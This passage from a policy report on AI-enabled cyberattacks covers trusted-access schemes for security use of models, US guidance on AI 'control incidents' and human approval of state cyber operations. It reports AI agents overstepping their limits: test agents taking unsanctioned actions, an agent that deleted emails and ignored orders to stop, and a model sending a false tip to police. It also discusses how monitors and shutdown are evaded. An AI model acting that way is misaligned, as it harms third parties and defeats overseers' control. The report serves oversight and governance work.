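Five cases that organisations chose to disclose can't show how common each kind of attack is, and even in these, investigators saw only part of what happened. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude, so a group that did most of its work with other models would look less capable in its records. CrowdStrike learned so much about the South Korean attacks partly because the attacker left configuration files and session histories in open directories. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports, and they may be the ones using private scaffolds or specialised models.

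Most of the investigators also had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic presents Claude as both a danger and a tool for defenders. CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, and National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) recommends the kind of product CrowdStrike sells, among other measures. OpenAI and AISI investigated failures in their own tests. These interests don't mean the accounts are wrong, and OpenAI and AISI both published details that embarrassed them.

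The Hugging Face case has the best evidence because the victim, the developer and outside researchers each examined it. The outside researchers took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so they can't confirm OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

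Nobody has counted the attacks that safeguards prevented. If a model refuses a request and the attacker gives up, there is no victim to report it. If the attacker switches to DeepSeek, the refusal may look like a success to the first company even though the attack went ahead. Counts of detected attacks don't solve this. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October by the time it reported on Vapor Panda. Attackers may have used agents more often, or CrowdStrike may have become better at recognising them.

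Records of near misses could provide some of the missing evidence. Eurasia Review proposes a standard record for control incidents, covering the agent's task and tools, the limit it breached, how people detected and contained it, and what happened to third parties. If developers and evaluators also recorded the number of test runs and which safeguards were on, a regulator could compare incidents across organisations. The US guidance recommends sharing such information but doesn't require it, and doesn't apply to attacks that people direct.

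## Deployment controls in operation

Deployment rules would have applied to more of those incidents than any other restriction, and AI companies already enforce some of these rules. Anthropic and OpenAI block certain security requests on their publicly available models, but allow more of them from customers who prove their identity and purpose.

Developers often introduce such controls when a model passes a capability threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' cyber thresholds concern whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can complete an attack without human help. The companies generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm and are the most likely to have a convincing false identity. Companies sometimes restrict a model when no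 threshold requires it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, for example, though it says its safety policy didn't require this.

### Sorting requests by risk

Anthropic filters security requests with probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal activations for signs of three categories of use. Prohibited use, such as developing a computer worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine), almost never has an innocent purpose. High-risk dual use, such as exploit development, has some legitimate purposes but could do serious harm. Ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is usually harmless.

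| Category | Examples | Models on general sale | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Worms, ransomware, mass data theft | Blocked | Still blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Exploits, offensive tools | Usually blocked | Allowed, depending on the customer's tier |
| Ordinary dual use | Finding vulnerabilities | Usually allowed | Allowed |

The photo company's requests could fall into all three categories in one conversation. Asking for a code review is ordinary dual use. A picture that takes control of the server is an exploit, so it is high-risk, and a program that used this picture to spread to other companies' servers would be prohibited. A picture that only crashes the service falls between the first two categories, but a filter has to assign it to one.

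Even an accurate filter will block many honest users. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a filter flags 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 95 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten flagged requests would be legitimate. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. The main argument for trusted access is that information about the customer can help distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones when the text of the request isn't enough.

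### Applying for access, step by step

A small security firm that tests clients' networks and wants Claude to write exploits would apply for Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

The first step is an identity check. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm must also prove that it does this kind of work. Either a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability or a recognised testing accreditation is enough. A firm with neither can offer other evidence, including a business registration at least a year old and two testers with offensive security certifications.

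The firm then states its purpose. Approval normally covers only work on the firm's own systems, so testing the photo company's network requires a second approval. Under the "managed service" option, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client a finished report, so the client never types a request or sees the model's raw output.

The tier determines which functions the firm can use:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply, and organisations have no default limit on the number of users.
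- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people in an organisation.
- Specialized Access covers offensive tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

To protect its access, the firm must also attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. It must replace its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. ARTEX agents have stolen such keys, and a stolen key is less useful if it expires within a week.

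Once Anthropic approves a firm, it keeps records of the firm's use to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the firm's access at its sole discretion.

This process checks the firm's identity much more thoroughly than its activities. Anthropic can verify a business registration, but it mostly has to take the firm's word that a client agreed to a test. The records may later reveal an unauthorised attack, possibly after it has caused damage.

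### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic's first access scheme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, was more selective and less restrictive. In April 2026 the company gave the model to chosen partners that maintain important software, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. The probes monitored all three categories but didn't block anything. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

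OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI added tiers in April for people willing to prove they were defenders. The program now operates as Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

| | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic's current scheme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
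|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Partners chosen by Anthropic | Approved applicants; individuals only in the lowest tier | Approved applicants; individuals normally only in Blue |
| What changes | Mythos Preview, without blocking | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on more models, plus cyber-specialised models |
| Strictest level | Single level | Specialized Access | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs its own approval |
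| Work for clients | Not specified | Separate approval | Separate partner programme |

The current schemes differ most in how they treat the newest models. Anthropic's tiers all cover the same models but allow different kinds of work. OpenAI's Blue customers get fewer refusals only on models such as GPT-6 Sol, while its Astra models keep their standard safeguards. A hospital's security team with Blue access therefore has to choose between a stronger model and a weaker one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

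Daybreak is also off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and on the newest models a user has to turn it on for each request. These requirements limit the harm from a careless employee or a hijacked account, but add another way for legitimate work to fail.

### Refusals, suspensions and results

Much more is public about the rules than about how well they work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Claude Code and getting approval a few days after registering. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but warns that high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. A wait of a few days is a minor nuisance for a planned test but a long time for someone responding to a break-in, as Hugging Face's staff were in July.

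Anthropic warns approved customers that its filters may still block permitted work, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about requests that look high-risk or ambiguous. In an example from OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the model declines to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw and offers a tool for detecting the flaw instead. That is a reasonable substitute if the customer only needs to find affected machines, but a penetration tester who has to show that an attacker could get in would still need the exploit.

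People can lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse. Individual Daybreak users must have a physical security key, and OpenAI can revoke their approval if they no longer have a qualifying one. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but the affected users had to apply again with no guarantee of success.

The GTG-1002 bans show that a developer can catch a capable group, though perhaps too late. Neither company's programme terms give the number of rejected applicants, wrongly blocked requests or accounts suspended for misuse. These figures, broken down by tier, would show whether stricter checks stop more attackers or just delay more defenders.

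The defensive results are also hard to attribute to selective access, because Glasswing partners had large usage credits as well as a better model. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the partners' repair times would be a better measure of success than the number of flaws found.

### Limits on the agent itself

An approved customer's agent can still attack the wrong system. OpenAI permits tests only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Both controls rely on promises, which an agent can break without its operator intending it.

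A network limit is harder to ignore. The testing firm could make an allowlist of the photo company's servers and send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that rejects every other address. If the agent tried to attack the photo company's payment provider, the connection would fail. OpenAI's default IP allowlist for API access to GPT-6 Cyber instead restricts the addresses from which customers can reach the model, so it makes a stolen key less useful but doesn't control what the agent attacks.

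Agent identifiers let a company tell its agents apart and control each separately. In May 2026, security agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies recommend that operators keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each identity to an authorised role, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't registered. The photo company could then let its repair agent read source code but not customers' pictures.

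An intruder's agent would have no entry in the registry, but it could exploit a flaw in the access check or steal a registered agent's key. Identifiers probably help more with tracing and stopping an organisation's own agents than with keeping intruders out. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a US government workshop that an agent may act through several connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. Revoking its credentials could cut it off from all of them.

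Cloud providers can enforce some of these limits, and developers already make access depend on whether they do. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this, so most Bedrock customers can't join the scheme. On one Google service, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Participants in the US workshop wanted stronger contracts covering vendors' responsibilities and when vendors must report incidents.

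Contracts like these work because Anthropic controls the model. If someone runs an open-weight model on rented processors, a government would have to impose duties on the cloud provider directly. It could require the provider to verify large customers and disconnect a machine when a victim reports an attack from it. The provider would have to act on limited evidence, since it may see the traffic leaving the machine but not the instructions given to the agent. These duties would not affect an attacker who uses their own hardware.

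### The October 2026 practices on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". The ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

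Deployment controls deal with control incidents such as those in OpenAI's and AISI's tests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition of a control incident also covers harm outside computer security, such as unauthorised payments. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An operator may not know at first whether it is facing a control incident or prompt injection, so it needs a response that works for both.

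The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities often. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, use an allowlist and a monitored gateway, and take particular care over any route the agent could use to copy model weights. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later steps. Operators can plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They should have a shutdown policy for unintended activity and monitoring failures. Before restarting an agent, they should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanism work.

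In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert. A shutdown policy agreed in advance might have helped by leaving them less to decide under pressure. Some of the response may have to be automatic. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from workshop participants that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the outsiders whom agents attack. He writes that four AI companies made roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions between July and October, and that about half of these actions reached an outside party. He adds that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, and that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that a model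 had sent to Philadelphia police. He also objects that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act, and suggests that the system receiving an agent's requests keep its own log. His company sells security services, but the suggestion is sensible because the agent can't easily alter that log.

The practices ask organisations to share information about incidents and near misses with the government, and with the public where appropriate, but compliance is voluntary. Making them compulsory would raise the cost problem described in Eurasia Review: smaller laboratories may be unable to afford independent evaluations and protected logs. Eurasia Review suggests shared testing facilities and common reporting templates to reduce the burden.

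### Once comparable weights are public

Trusted access works only while attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. The lag of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured may vary by skill. GLM-5.3's weights became public about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the model roughly matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits. But Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview on the institute's simulated company network.

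So an access rule mostly protects the closed models' current lead. If that lead lasts four months, a testing firm that waits two weeks for approval loses about 11% of it. Software makers can do a lot in four months, but many hospitals take months to install a patch.

Each new closed model can restore the lead over open-weight models, but that lead helps only against attacks that open-weight models can't already carry out. Vapor Panda and the attacker in South Korea have already used open-weight models against real organisations, largely with familiar techniques. An identity check on the next Claude or GPT model won't protect a company that open-weight models can already break into.

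Open weights undermine the controls that require a provider to recognise and refuse an attacker. Network limits and agent registries on the defender's own systems last longer because they don't depend on where an attacker got the model. The October practices also remain useful for developers and evaluators, who can isolate an agent whether or not its weights are public.

### Unequal access for defenders

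Selective access can leave some defenders worse protected than others. A small company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff has to prove it has a security programme, for example with a security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier, even if they write exploits to demonstrate flaws to software makers.

Access also depends on location, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access, so a well-run foreign company might be turned down because of its government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Because the US government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, a foreign grid operator may need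 American approval for its most sensitive tests, and the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that such approval can end suddenly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about advances in AI and argues that they are stronger if they work together.

The companies have some good replies. Anybody can use the ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Defense Access is available to open-source maintainers and individual researchers, and Anthropic says it suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Small organisations can also benefit indirectly, by hiring an approved testing firm or installing Glasswing partners' fixes to shared software.

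Fixing shared software doesn't help a company whose weakness is an old password or a badly configured server, and attackers exploited such weaknesses in the real campaigns. Hiring a tester to find them costs money, though automation could lower the price. Approving many more organisations for access would help some of these companies, but an attacker could steal access from any approved organisation. Widening the Defense tier seems easier to justify than widening access to exploit writing, because it would serve most small organisations without giving them the most dangerous functions.

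Defenders who can't get approval can still run open-weight models, as Hugging Face did when commercial safeguards blocked its investigation. If a government restricted open releases to make trusted access more effective, many of the defenders that the access schemes already exclude would lose this option.

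## Legal texts on human control of state cyber operations

Trusted access does little to limit what states do, because a government that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to pass an AI company's identity check. The rule that lawyers and diplomats have mostly discussed for states is human control over what an autonomous system does. They wrote most of the texts on it with missiles and drones in mind, and the most detailed American text excludes cyber operations.

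### How states use frontier models

States rarely describe their own cyber operations, so there is little public evidence. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, that make it possible to use their models on classified systems. The article also mentions press reports from June suggesting that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive operations. This account is second-hand and doesn't include what the model does in those operations or what a person has to approve.

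Slightly more is known about other countries because their victims and suppliers publish information. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) cites Microsoft's finding that a Russian military intelligence unit used language models to research satellite communications and help with scripting. This was modest compared with GTG-1002's use of Claude about a year later. In August 2026 Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack that it suspected China-linked groups had carried out. According to Just Security, the Israeli company Dream concluded that agents running in open-source scaffolds had explored government systems, stolen data and then moved on to the government's IT suppliers.

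### What a person could be required to approve

"Human control" can mean very different things depending on what the person has to approve:

- the operation as a whole;
- each target;
- each exploit;
- each move into a new network;
- any destructive effect, such as erasing data or shutting down a machine.

It also matters when the person gets involved. The agent may have to wait for somebody's approval before acting, or it may act while somebody watches and can intervene. The weakest form of control is a power to stop the agent, which doesn't require anyone to be watching. Military writers often call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop", but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that these aren't universally agreed legal categories. How much control a person really has depends on the system's design and on whether they can intervene in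 time.

Supervising a hacking agent is difficult because it works so fast. At ARTEX's speed of 1,500 commands an hour, an agent will run about 75 more commands if its supervisor takes three minutes to notice a mistake and react.

A stop command can also fail. Saito and colleagues describe an agent whose user had told it to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any. The agent lost this instruction when its scaffold condensed its memory. It then began deleting emails and ignored repeated orders to stop until the user shut the process down by hand. An operator might not be able to shut down an agent this way if it has copied parts of itself onto machines in another country.

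### One operation under each rule

Suppose a military cyber unit wants to disable a server that a hostile intelligence service uses to control hacked computers. The server and its backup are in a commercial data centre that also hosts a clinic's records. Working alone, an AI agent would take four hours to cross three networks, use eight exploits and erase both machines. It would run 1,500 commands an hour, or 6,000 in total.

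The table shows the delay if each approval takes five minutes, which is within the two to ten minutes GTG-1002's operator spent on a review in Anthropic's example. It also shows the delay if each approval takes two hours because a senior officer or lawyer has to make the decision.

| A person approves | Approvals | Delay at 5 minutes each | Delay at 2 hours each | What the approval could prevent |
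|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation | 1 | 5 minutes | 2 hours | An attack that nobody in charge wanted |
| Each target | 2 | 10 minutes | 4 hours | An attack on the clinic's server by mistake |
| Each new network | 3 | 15 minutes | 6 hours | Spread to the data centre's other customers |
| Each exploit | 8 | 40 minutes | 16 hours | A crash of shared equipment, or the exposure of a secret flaw |
| The destructive effect | 1 | 5 minutes | 2 hours | Erasing machines when the damage or the political risk is too great |
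| Every command | 6,000 | 500 hours | 12,000 hours | Most mistakes, if the reviewer stays attentive |

Requiring a person to approve every command would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The other rules would cause much less delay. If a person had to approve the targets, the new networks and the destructive effect, the operation would need six approvals. These would add half an hour to a four-hour operation with a reviewer on call, or 12 hours with a senior officer who takes two hours each time. The unit could get some approvals before the agent starts, when a delay matters less.

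Each rule has a weakness. A reviewer who approves a target usually relies on information that the agent collected, which may be wrong, as GTG-1002's operators found. A rule about new networks has to define a network, which is hard to do for a data centre where many customers share equipment. A rule about destructive effects doesn't restrict espionage.

Approving an operation as a whole does very little to prevent unintended spread. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. No AI was involved, and people presumably approved the release. A requirement that a person approve each new network would have ruled out malware that spreads by itself.

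None of these rules protects a victim whom a government deliberately attacks, as GTG-1002's campaign showed. Human control mainly reduces harm from an agent's mistakes, while restrictions on exploit data or scaffolds are meant to reduce a different kind of harm.

### State responsibility and the law of armed conflict

Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what its own forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. They aren't a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of customary law. The articles also make a state responsible for what private groups do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

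A state probably couldn't escape responsibility for the attack on the data centre by arguing that nobody had approved the exploit that crashed the clinic's records. That gives the state a reason to supervise its agents, but the articles contain no rules on how to do so. A victim can also use the articles only after somebody has established who ran the agent. Baldoni (2026) writes in *Fighting AI with AI* that investigators would have to work out whether a state had ordered the harmful behaviour, or whether it came from unexpected autonomous action, a malfunction or a hijacking.

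International humanitarian law applies only during armed conflict, so it doesn't cover ordinary peacetime espionage. It requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check that the target is military, and it forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander could hardly meet these duties without knowing what an AI agent was going to attack. But the law doesn't require a person to approve each target or exploit, and how far it applies to operations that only erase data is unsettled.

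Saito and colleagues look at the narrower problem of when a civilian who takes part in cyber operations loses legal protection from attack. In the Russia–Ukraine war, the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine attracted about 300,000 subscribers on Telegram within weeks, and its in-house team probably has links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services.

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), one condition is that the person's act causes the harm directly, either in a single causal step or as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes the harm. Designing or making weapons doesn't meet this condition, even if the attack would have been impossible without them.

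The article applies this test to three volunteers. The first uses a language model to help write an attack program and then launches it personally. The second uses an agent but approves each exploitation step. Both cause the harm directly. The third gives a multi-agent system a goal, launches it and leaves. The system then makes the decisions that cause the harm, so more than one causal step separates the volunteer from the harm, and no other people carry out the operation. Saito and colleagues conclude that, under the guidance, this volunteer would by default be in the same category as a weapons researcher.

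The result is perverse, because a volunteer who carefully checks each step can lawfully become a target, while one who walks away may remain protected. It can also be challenged, because the guidance treats laying a mine or a booby trap as direct participation, even though the person may be far away when it explodes. Saito and colleagues reply that a person who lays a mine has already built the important decisions into it, whereas an agent makes its own decisions.

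How convincing that is depends on how specific the instructions are. An agent ordered to erase two named servers by a set route has few important decisions left to make, while one ordered to weaken the enemy's intelligence service has to make nearly all of them. Saito and colleagues use the term "goal-specification granularity" for how much of the decision-making the person has fixed by the time they launch the system. They divide it into five levels and find that existing technical instruments for governing AI don't record it.

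### Directive 3000.09 and its cyber exclusion

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case.

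The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained a similar exclusion. The directive covers only the department, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not bind the CIA.

Extending the directive to cyber agents might change less than it seems. Its strictest requirement is that senior officials approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. Once officials have approved the system, nobody has to approve each target. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon official said in 2023 that the directive doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

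A provision that would be more useful for the data-centre operation requires a weapon to complete its task within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask for more instructions. If the "area" were a list of permitted networks, the agent would have to stop or ask before entering the clinic's systems.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and an update could keep the cyber exclusion or remove it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for counting the software that chooses targets as part of a weapon system, as well as the drone or munition that strikes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a more basic problem, that nobody can agree on what "autonomous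 weapons" means.

Despite the exclusion, American cyber units still need approval for their operations. Separate and largely classified rules determine who can give it, and a 2018 memorandum made it easier for the president to delegate that decision to the defence secretary. The public record doesn't show whether these rules mention AI agents.

### Two presidential memorandums

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) orders the update to the directive. Its stated aim is to speed up the use of AI, and it blames earlier administrations for excessive bureaucracy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) nevertheless counts it as part of a shift towards caution.

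The memorandum requires AI systems for national security to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". In the data-centre operation, this would require people to supervise the system and have some means of intervening, but not to approve targets or exploits. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, which could contain stricter rules.

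Another clause removes the supplier's power to suspend access, a control that civilian customers are subject to. Agencies must ensure that, without government approval, no company can disable, degrade, or substantially change a system the military depends on. A government has good reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise cut off a unit in the middle of an operation, but it leaves the government as the only party able to stop its own agent.

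The second memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), is closer to a rule on approving cyber operations. It creates a programme in which vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) dates the memorandum to 12 August and lists ransomware and phishing among the crimes such groups commit.

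Suppose the server in the data centre belonged to a ransomware gang instead of an intelligence service. A company could propose an operation against it, but would need written approval before acting. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, would have to review the plan. They can't approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If erasing the server was likely to kill or seriously injure the clinic's patients, they would have to refuse.

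If the company discovered that it had exceeded the approved limits, for example by entering an American-owned system, it would have to stop and notify the government immediately. The government can also require it to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract.

The memorandum requires approval of an operation and probably of its targets, but not of individual exploits or moves between networks. The company then has a duty to stop, but only once it notices the problem, and AISI took three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions. Just Security observes that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents from the programme. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the effort succeeds.

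The programme could also draw companies into conflicts with states. Officials are to assume that a criminal group doesn't belong to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, although governments often hide such links.

### The Political Declaration and the nuclear statement

The US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration covers military AI in general, without the cyber exclusion in Directive 3000.09, so it applies to an army's hacking agent but may not apply to one used by a civilian intelligence agency.

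States that endorse the declaration agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that staff should learn not to trust automated systems too readily, and that militaries should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the data-centre operation, these commitments cover oversight and the power to stop the system, but not approval of each target. The declaration isn't legally binding.

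The first version of the declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 omitted this. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain such control. Their statement is short and has no means of verification, but it shows that two rivals can agree on human control when the decision is rare, the consequences are enormous, and neither wants to leave it to a machine.

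Cyber operations differ in most of these respects. States carry them out constantly and in secret, and most do limited damage. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it doesn't stop either country from sending an agent into the other's nuclear command systems, even though a mistake there could contribute to the disaster the statement is meant to prevent.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

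The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. They called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Outlook India reports that in September 2026 states agreed on basic elements of a definition.

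A hacking agent fits such definitions badly. Outlook India explains that, under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon uses sensors to detect features such as heat, shape or movement, compares them with a target profile and applies force. The data-centre agent selects a server without human help, but it isn't obvious that erasing a hard disk counts as applying force. The case for calling an agent a weapon would be stronger if it opened the gates of a dam.

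The Los Angeles Times reports that in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Campaigners blamed military powers such as Russia and the US for blocking stronger language. The talks work by consensus, so any country can prevent an agreement.

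That outcome concerned weapons that kill people, which most participating countries wanted to regulate. Adding cyber agents would widen the disagreement because states would have to discuss tools whose existence many of them keep secret.

### Would human approval help?

Part of the case for human control is the risk of escalation. Just Security warns that an AI agent ordered to attack real systems could do more damage than its operators expected, hit the wrong organisation or interfere with another American operation. It also warns that an adversary might respond with military force. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face could contact the police and compare findings with OpenAI. A foreign intelligence service that found an American agent in its network would have much less reason to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

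Accountability is another reason for human control. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people ran 1.5 million accounts, nearly 90 each. They argue that responsibility becomes much harder to trace when so few people control so many agents. If a named officer has to approve each target, investigators at least know whom to ask.

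*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes unpublished US targeting guidance from April 2026. The guidance predicts a shift to systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says that faster warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

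Speed is a better argument for autonomous defence than for autonomous attack. The unit attacking the data centre could usually wait half an hour, but a defender often can't, because an intruder working at ARTEX's speed would run 125 commands during a five-minute approval. Baldoni suggests that governments authorise limited defensive actions in advance, such as blocking connections, cancelling passwords and isolating machines, but require specific authorisation before anyone enters an adversary's or another country's systems.

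Directive 3000.09 offers a precedent for such an exception. It exempts some supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The distinction between defense and attack is less clear in a network than around a base, because blocking traffic from a shared server can cut off innocent users abroad. But the defender can usually restore the traffic, while a break-in may provoke an irreversible response.

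Another objection is that approval becomes a formality. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute warned that AI was on course to crowd out human decision-making in warfare, including in cyberattacks, according to a UN News report reposted by kolaking (*AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*).

The risk depends on how many decisions each person has to make. In a campaign like Vapor Panda's, with more than 200 targets in 11 days, approving every target would mean about 18 decisions a day, which one attentive person could manage. If each target took eight exploits, approving every exploit would mean about 145 decisions a day, or 12 hours of work at five minutes each. A tired reviewer would probably start approving exploits without reading them.

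Just Security therefore proposes that any AI operations under the August programme require more than approval. Companies would test agents on realistic cyber ranges, senior officials would certify them, and operators would monitor them in real time and be able to shut them down. The proposal also calls for a narrower set of targets and tamper-proof logs. These measures could make it harder for a government to overestimate its control. Convincing a rival of that control is a separate problem, because the rival may detect the attack on its network without knowing that an officer approved it.

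## Verification studies: what outsiders could observe

A state that finds an intruder in its network can study the attack, but it can't see the order behind it or how the attacker trained the agent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that robust agreements on building cyberweapons are infeasible because states can build and stockpile them in secret. They are much more hopeful about rules for the work done in data centres. They think states can't verify compliance with such rules today, but could after five years of serious effort.

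The four restrictions fall between these two cases, because some of the work they cover takes place in large data centres and some needs only a few processors or a laptop.

### Checking a declared training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state has declared all of its computing.

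Suppose a treaty bars developers from rewarding models for break-ins outside licensed cyber ranges. A developer declares a large training run and says it contains only ordinary programming tasks. The developer gives inspectors a training plan covering the data, the algorithm and the settings. The inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declared inventory.

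They then need evidence of what the chips did. One method uses cryptographic commitments, each a short string calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file, but if the developer later produces an altered version, the string won't match. During training, security features in the chips, or devices attached to the network, would produce commitments to the code, the data and the model as it develops.

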